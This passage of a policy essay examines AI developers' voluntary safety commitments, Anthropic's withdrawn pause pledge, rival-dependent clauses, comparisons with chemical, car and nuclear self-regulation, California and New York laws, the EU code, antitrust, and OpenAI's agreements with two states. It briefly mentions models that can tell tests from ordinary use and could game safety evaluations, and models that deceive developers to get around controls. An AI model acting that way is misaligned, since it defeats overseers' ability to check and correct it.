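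The third version, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable national spy agencies.

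Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, sets out the collective action argument behind these. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

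An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its rivals. Two of its three commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
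- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their safety or delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The third commitment puts practical precedent in writing, because Anthropic has to act when another company adopts a good practice. But none of the three commits Anthropic to a delay when several developers are equally advanced and at least one is careless, which is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company.

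Critics objected to the rewrite. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. One Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". An Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

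It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the pledge than that it broke it. The company says the situation that would have forced a choice had not yet arisen. It also announced the change openly and explained it at length, which makes a deception case unlikely. It added new measures, including regular public reports on risk and, in certain circumstances, outside review of them. But a promise to pause is meant to hold even when pausing hurts the company commercially. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, so a pledge that couldn't survive it was always weaker than it seemed. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own thresholds.

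### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers loosened their promises too, most of them before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still counted the provision as a retreat.

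In September 2025, Google DeepMind presented the third version of its framework as stronger, and it did add harmful manipulation to the dangers covered. Stelling and colleagues found that it had also become vaguer. The second version named three internal councils that would oversee decisions, whereas the third refers to an "appropriate governance function". The third version also removes the number from a threshold that had mentioned doubling the pace of AI research. The company may now also weigh how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models. Meta's threshold similarly applies only if a model would "uniquely" make some catastrophe possible, so it wouldn't apply if a competitor's model already made that catastrophe possible.

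xAI's changes were simpler. A draft from February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version there is no such commitment to outside tests, and the company "may" notify law enforcement. The draft had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which xAI removed after releasing Grok 4, a model whose hacking skills exceeded them. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a log explaining its changes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or had simply lowered their standards.

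Clauses that refer to rivals have a particular weakness, which a small calculation shows. Suppose that the riskiest model on the market carries a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Five developers then release models in turn, each judging that its own is only a tenth riskier than the riskiest one already available. The fifth model carries a risk of:

1% × 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6%

No developer has taken a step that looks reckless, yet the riskiest model is now 60 percent more dangerous than the riskiest model at the start. A fixed threshold of 1.2 percent would have stopped the second developer.

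The companies' argument has some merit. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. A company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But each company's excuse for relaxing its commitments depends on others behaving badly, and each clause that allows this excuse makes bad behavior more likely. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support a slowdown if others joined, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would judge it.

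A conditional promise is also weak evidence of an industry custom. If an injured person argues in court that leading developers pause when their safeguards are inadequate, the defendant can now cite those developers' own policies to show that they reserve the right to continue if their rivals do.

### Lessons from other industries

Researchers have had decades to study whether companies in other industries kept similar promises. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a program the main American chemical industry association launched in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The association didn't require outside audits at first, and members that fell short faced no real penalty.

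King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, evaluated the program using the emissions that American plants had to report to the government. They estimated the toxic pollution expected from a plant of a given size and type, then tracked how members and non-members changed over time. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the program and found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16 percent. One explanation is that the program's good reputation protected members from pressure to improve.

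This result is a concern for the AI commitments because no comparable study of them exists. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they couldn't show whether signing made a company safer. Repeating King and Lenox's test would require a measure of harm that every developer had to report, like the chemical industry's emissions.

In 1998 the European carmakers' association agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. The Commission said it would consider legislation if they failed. New cars averaged about 154 grams in 2008. The target applied to the industry as a whole, so a carmaker could keep selling heavy cars and rely on others to cut emissions.

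In 2009, the European Union passed a law that gave each manufacturer its own target, set so that the industry would average 130 grams by 2015, and fined those that missed. The industry reached 130 grams two years early, but some of the reduction appeared only in laboratory tests. The gap between official test results and emissions on the road grew from under 10 percent in 2001 to around 40 percent by 2015, as carmakers learned to do well on the test. AI developers could do the same with safety evaluations, particularly since some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

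The American nuclear industry is the encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. A federal regulator backs up this system and can shut a plant down. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so the improvement was not all due to the institute.

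| Program | Measurable target | Penalty for an individual company | Threat of law | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care, early years | Mostly management practices | None in practice | General pressure after Bhopal | Members improved more slowly than non-members |
| Carmakers' agreement, 1998 | Yes, but for the industry as a whole | None | Stated, but distant | Missed |
| European law, 2009 | Yes, for each manufacturer | Fines | Already law | Met early, partly on paper |
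| Nuclear peer inspection | Yes, for each plant | Insurance costs, pressure from peers | Regulator could close a plant | Large improvement |
| AI commitments | Rarely | None in the commitments themselves | Uneven | Patchy compliance, some promises withdrawn |

Three industries are too few to prove a general rule, but the carmakers' case suggests that a numerical target and a warning aren't enough if no single company is accountable for the result. The White House and Seoul commitments mostly lack even a numerical target. The Accord's December deadlines are an improvement because they apply to each company, and anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor. But they test only whether a company has an auditor, not whether the auditor finds anything, so they are closer to the chemical industry's codes of practice than to the carmakers' target in grams per kilometer.

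The nuclear example also qualifies the common recommendation, made by Wang and colleagues, that companies publish proof that they keep their commitments. The nuclear institute keeps its plant reports confidential, but its inspections are effective because the people who read the reports, including other chief executives and the insurer, can impose consequences for a bad grade. An auditor who reported only to an AI company's own board would reach neither the public nor outsiders with that power.

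Reactor operators also had an unusually strong reason to police one another. As Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), they believed that one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Most were also local monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by helping one another. AI developers are in a partly similar position, since a disaster at one laboratory would bring regulation on all of them. But they can lose customers by helping one another, and their competitor clauses show how much this matters.

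Developers' recent behavior under the threat of law fits the European pattern fairly well. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In the same period, four of the five weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. California and the European Union require the largest developers to have a framework, but no American law requires a company to stop training a model when it reaches the company's own threshold for stopping.

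## How commitments become law, and who writes them

A legislature can turn a voluntary commitment into a duty for every company a statute covers, including those that never signed the commitment. It can do this before the practice is customary or the commitment is well kept. Legislation is therefore the most direct way for a promise to set a standard for companies that didn't make it, and California, New York and the European Union have all used legislation this way for safety frameworks.

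### Trying a practice before requiring it

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as trials for later laws. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, presents this view most fully. It describes a process that starts when a single company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments then bring several companies together around broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. The companies work out how to meet those goals, and the methods that work become best practice. If too few companies follow them, or if they aren't strict enough, legislators make them binding and can add requirements. Airlines similarly adopted technical standards through trade associations before federal regulators built formal rules on them.

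The argument for waiting to legislate is that legislators often get untested rules wrong. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law meant to protect the environment. Full reviews under it sometimes take more than four or five years, and lawsuits add to the delay, so the law has held up clean energy projects. Trying a practice before it becomes law lets everyone find such problems while companies can still drop it.

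California followed this sequence closely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, repeats the finding almost word for word. Both legislatures thus gave the companies' own practice as a reason for requiring it, which is the clearest evidence so far that AI commitments can become a benchmark for companies that didn't make them.

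A voluntary trial can mislead legislators, though, because a company that acts alone bears costs it wouldn't bear if its rivals had to do the same. Suppose a two-month delay for extra testing costs one developer $300 million because its customers switch to a competitor. If every developer had to delay, customers couldn't avoid the delay by switching, and the cost might be only $30 million. The trial would show a cost of $300 million, when a law would impose something closer to $30 million. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause therefore suggests that one company couldn't sustain such a promise, but it is weak evidence about whether a law could require pauses of everyone.

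Wildeford accepts much of this and compares AI safety to labor standards, where companies also need a law to stop them from undercutting one another. The essay raises a further worry about time. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and industries usually learn from their failures. A dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a disaster caused by AI might be too large to learn from.

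### What legislators kept, dropped and tightened

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both cover developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of those models. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can do this, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

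| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish one and follow it | The same, but "in detail" | Follow one and give it to the Commission |
| Danger thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses and must justify its choice |
| Stopping if risk is too high | Promised "in the extreme" | Not required | Not required | Continue only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
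| Outside evaluators | As appropriate | Describe how the company uses them | The same, but "in detail" | Required, with exceptions |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Publish them with reasons within 30 days | The same | Report them to the Commission |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
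| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act, the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Start date | May 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The promise to protect model weights shows how a voluntary commitment can become law. In 2023 seven companies told the White House that they would secure their unreleased weights, including against insiders. The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, asks signatories to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for the same purpose. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how it secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". The law adds a penalty, but none of the three texts specifies how good the security has to be. Under SB 53, a developer could still narrow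 its protection against insiders, as Anthropic did in May 2025, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Legislators tightened some other clauses. The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes to their approach but set no deadline. SB 53 sets one and also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's wording is a little stricter. A California framework must describe how a company "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, which the responsible agency in California lacks.

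Both states' laws omit the most demanding promise that companies volunteered at Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed above the company's own thresholds. Under either law, a company has to stop only if its own framework requires it to, and the framework doesn't have to include that requirement.

Legislators in both states had tried to go further. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review. FPF's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) highlights the ban as a difference from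 SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to changes. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law also omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts had required.

MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York also cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. An analysis for the California Legislature records the same reduction in a late version of SB 53. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A 3 percent fine under the AI Act would cost the same company $1.5 billion.

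California's late changes also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under that heading. OpenAI might have had to report it under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill published by Rep. Trahan's office, reuses much of California's definition but drops the injury requirement, so any loss of control would count.

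Some advocates consider SB 53 too weak to copy. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, preferred the RAISE Act as New York had first passed it. The group wanted federal agencies to set formal standards, drawing on best practices "emerging from industry commitments", and to hold companies to them. Officials could then choose the best of what companies promise, whereas SB 53 mostly leaves that choice to each company. Four months later, New York removed from the act the deployment ban that the group had praised.

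### How the European code reaches companies that didn't sign

The EU code keeps the Seoul promise to stop. Its signatories agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgment, but it must document its reasoning for the Commission. The Commission can disagree, and since August 2026 it can impose fines for breaches of the Act.

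The code also puts pressure on companies that don't sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The company may also receive more requests for information than a signatory would.

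This is close to what supporters of the Accord might hope for. Companies that stay out don't have to follow the agreed text, but a regulator measures them against it. But the arrangement depends on the AI Act. Without it, Meta would not have to demonstrate compliance, and the code would be another set of promises. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission accept binding commitments from an individual developer.

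The American laws are less secure. DWT notes that a Trump executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and says the California and New York statutes could be prime targets. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. A weak federal statute could therefore leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

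### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 makes a large developer liable for failing to follow its own framework. This addresses the complaint that nobody can enforce a company's promises, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI's conduct suggests that this is a real risk.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. It is separate from the company's older and better-known policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, which was last updated in April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, compared the two section by section and called the newer one "watered-down".

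| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping development when a model reaches the "critical" level | Included | Absent |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Assigned to an internal Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to that group |
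| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

The comparison includes no response from OpenAI. The document's purpose explains some of the difference, since a company writing a framework to satisfy a statute need not include more than the statute requires. SB 53 requires only a description of how a developer approaches outside testing, and "may solicit" is arguably a description. OpenAI's lawyers also had good reason to be careful, because some critics had claimed that the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, broke California's AI safety laws. Any firm promise in the new document could have led to similar accusations, with penalties of up to $1 million each.

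OpenAI can also fairly point out that it didn't withdraw the older framework. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work when its model Astra approached the critical level for hacking. If the law had forced OpenAI to put every promise in one enforceable document, the company might have dropped the stricter ones. Keeping both documents at least preserves a public standard that outsiders can use to judge the company.

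But the older framework has been a poor guide to what OpenAI would do in an emergency. It does not set out safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. The company designated Astra as critical for hacking without having added them. On 18 August it announced it would update the framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The critics concluded that OpenAI was improvising its precautions for Astra.

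The narrower document might protect OpenAI less than it appears to. SB 53 separately prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule also covers statements outside the compliance framework. If OpenAI told the public that it would stop development at the critical level while planning to continue, California's attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework was misleading. SB 53 also requires the compliance framework to address risks from internal use, so the newer document may fall short of the statute if it leaves out most internal models.

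### The objection that signatories write rules they already meet

The Accord's signatories anticipated that legislators might adopt its commitments. According to Republic World, the Accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Critics consider that sentence the most valuable part of the Accord for the companies. AI Central argues that if legislators adopt the four layers of controls, the signatories will have written the rules and shown that they comply before the rules take effect. Developers of open-weight models, mid-sized competitors and independent researchers would then have to build auditing and oversight systems from scratch. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape regulation to serve their own interests.

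FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson expressed a similar suspicion in September, shortly before the Accord. He said at Georgetown University that when companies ask Washington for both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, "all of my alarm bells go off". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he accused them of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for the exemption a few days earlier. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the administration was describing the request as digging a moat, the business term for an advantage that keeps competitors out.

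Fixed costs give the objection some force. If a compulsory audit costs $20 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.04 percent of it, while one with $600 million pays 3.3 percent. The smaller company might have to raise its prices or stop training frontier models.

But the state laws don't fit this account well. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the $500 million threshold puts the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. A smaller company that trains a covered model still has to report critical incidents and avoid misleading claims, but its transparency report can contain little more than contact details, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

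Such a company also needs a lot of money before the law affects it at all. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so at a rental price of $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would cost about:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

70 million chip-hours × $2 = $140 million

Newer chips reduce the figure, but a short report is still a minor expense next to the training.

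AI Central is also wrong that every signatory already had all four layers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in June that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

A more convincing version of the objection is that leading companies make the rules too easy for themselves. The history of the two state laws fits this better than it fits a plot against small rivals. Legislators dropped the restrictions on deployment, cut the penalties and kept the requirement for frameworks, which most leading developers had already published. A developer that already had a framework therefore had little to fear from the final laws. Company lobbying may not explain all of these changes. Hochul's complaint about vague obligations was reasonable, since there is no agreed way to measure an "unreasonable" risk from a model.

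Defenders of industry's role usually argue that only the leading developers know what is workable, because they have the strongest models, the staff who test them and the records of what went wrong. A legislator who has never seen a dangerous-capability test can't easily judge whether companies can run one in a week or need three months. Anthropic learned by trying that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

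That is a good reason to consult the companies, but a weaker reason to let them write the rules. Companies also know which requirements would cost them most, and they have an incentive to call those unworkable. New York's approach deals with this better than California's. New York is setting up an office to oversee frontier developers. Large developers will pay for it, and it will receive their incident reports and assessments of internal risks. Over time, its staff could learn enough to write requirements without relying on the companies' account of what is possible.

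### Why agreement among rivals raises antitrust questions

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically, but they usually judge agreements on technical standards case by case, because common standards can help customers. A joint promise to hire auditors looks like a standard, but one to delay new models looks more like a limit on output.

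Good intentions don't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would have to explain how their argument differed.

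Another Supreme Court case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), bears more directly on standards that later become law. A private association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments routinely adopted. When a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, sought approval for its product, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed 394 to 390. The Court held that the steel companies could not escape antitrust liability by describing their campaign as an attempt to influence legislation.

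Companies are generally allowed to lobby a legislature together, even for a law that hurts their rivals. But the Accord's signatories have also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and SB 53 requires every large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". What the signatories agree on at those meetings could therefore affect Microsoft and Amazon without a new vote in California, although either company could comply by describing an approach that gives the signatories' standards little weight. If the signatories wrote a standard designed to exclude open-weight models, a competitor could argue that they had done what the steel companies did.

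Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", along with a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The Indian Express reported that several experts agreed, citing an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

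Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected that a "small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules under a waiver. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so stricter rules might burden it more than most companies. Still, his objection is stronger against a waiver than against the Accord, because a waiver would remove one of the few legal checks on how the leading companies treat everyone else.

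The legal uncertainty matters most for a slowdown, because agreeing on a release date is harder to defend than sharing information about a security flaw. Companies also have less official guidance than before. A Mercatus Center fellow notes in a comment that the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, are no longer in force, and that the FTC and the Justice Department asked in February 2026 whether they should write new ones. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he was open to "creative solutions" but would continue to take action against unlawful collaboration.

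The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Courts require evidence that competitors actually agreed, so similar speeches won't be enough. The Accord, signed eleven days later, is an explicit agreement, but it covers controls and audits and doesn't commit anyone to release fewer models.

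### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, giving the public an unusually direct look at a developer writing its own rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

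The complaints about the bill were mostly that it required too little of developers, including Anthropic. Without licenses for evaluators, it would be unclear who is qualified to audit a model, a question the Accord also leaves open. It would also be hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, since most of the evidence would be inside the company and a court might need weeks to consider it.

Yet even this draft would have let the government block a model for being too dangerous. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act punish violations with fines but don't give officials that power. How much the bill would have improved on existing law depended heavily on which state laws it displaced. If it had overridden the duty to publish and follow a framework, developers could have exchanged a modest obligation that applies every day for a stronger one that the government might never manage to enforce.

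## OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware as a test case

A government can also obtain safety terms without passing a law if a company needs something from it. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and it accepted about twenty conditions in return. This is the clearest example so far of a frontier developer negotiating a safety agreement with governments.

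### The bargain

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to hand the whole business to a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have concentrated on charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

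The states' leverage came from charity law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Either attorney general could have argued in court that the recapitalization plan diverted charitable assets to private investors.

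Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the plan. In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the new corporation, and they spent the next five months negotiating the details. California's agreement is dated 27 October. The next day, Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same conditions, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

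### What the California agreement requires

The safety terms in the California Department of Justice's 28-paragraph *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) mostly specify who makes decisions and what they may consider, and none sets a test that a model has to pass.

| Paragraph | What it provides |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest |
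| 11 | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| 18 | Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and nonprofit directors twice a year |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes, such as a new controlling owner or a new mission |
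| 23 | The terms apply only to the two parties and do not determine their rights in any other transaction or lawsuit |
| 24 | Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco |
| 27 | The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing |
| 28 | The attorney general relies on OpenAI's information being accurate, "reserves all rights and waives none" |

Paragraph 8 is unusual because directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its purpose against profit. If delaying a risky model by a month would cost shareholders $500 million, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss. But they could still consider the medical research that an earlier release would speed up, or argue that a less careful rival would take the lead if OpenAI waited.

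Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, raised a different objection in Fortune (2026). He pointed out that OpenAI's mission does not explicitly mention safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. Paragraph 8 partly addresses this by requiring directors to apply the mission to safety decisions. But he is right that a goal as broad as benefiting all of humanity gives a judge little basis for finding that a particular release violated it.

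Under paragraph 11, OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release even if the model stays below the thresholds the company set for itself, so generous thresholds don't guarantee that a model can be released. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and is barred from joining the corporation's. Outsiders can't see how far the committee's authority extends. An internal resolution of September 2024 defines its powers, and a contract gives it a right of approval over the corporation's safety decisions, but Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has published neither document.

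The notice period in paragraph 19 gives California time to review a proposed change but no power to veto it. The attorney general can hire experts for the review at the nonprofit's expense, but would have to persuade a court to stop the change. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, and under paragraph 2 the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give them up.

The agreement is legally stronger than a company pledge because OpenAI needs California's written consent to end it, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own. It is weaker than a consent decree because changes do not need a judge's approval, so a later attorney general could release OpenAI privately. It also sets no penalties. If OpenAI broke a term, California would have to ask the San Francisco court to decide what remedy the breach warranted.

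### Whether the agreement sets a precedent

The agreement can't be a binding precedent because no court decided anything. This is explicit in paragraph 23, but it would be true without it. The paragraph mainly stops either party from using the agreement against the other in a different case.

The agreements would also have little persuasive force. Neither attorney general published a finding that OpenAI's original plan was illegal, and the California text contains no reasoning about what charity law requires. A court deciding whether another nonprofit could convert would learn only what these two officials had accepted. Footnote 12 of the du Pont decision suggests that judges give such evidence little weight.

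Officials can easily set aside an earlier deal, as California's own history shows. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, began as a nonprofit and moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. It gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that more than 60 California nonprofits wanted Bonta to follow that example and make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. He negotiated a different arrangement and was not obliged to explain why.

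Other companies could still copy the terms without permission, because paragraph 23 concerns legal rights. Some terms would be easier to adopt than others.

| Term | Could a developer without a controlling nonprofit adopt it? |
| --- | --- |
| Public report on progress toward the mission | Yes |
| Regular meetings with an attorney general | Yes, if the official agrees |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | A public benefit corporation could write this into its charter; a conventional company has no such mission to apply |
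| Committee that can halt releases | Yes, but the committee would answer to the company's own board |
| Nonprofit appoints the directors and approves major changes | No, unless the company created a separate body with those powers |

Anthropic, which was not a party to the agreement, published a similar public report, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and promised one every year. It ends with comments from the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for publishing, so the similarity is not evidence of copying.

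The power to halt a release would be more valuable, but it has apparently not spread to other agreements. The White House Accord, which OpenAI signed eleven months later, gives its board committees no power to stop anything. If OpenAI's agreement had become the industry benchmark, the Accord would have been an obvious place to include this power.

The states' leverage over OpenAI is the hardest part to copy. Google and Meta have always been ordinary businesses, so an attorney general can't use charity law to demand a safety committee from them. They can use the OpenAI agreements as a model, but they don't have to.

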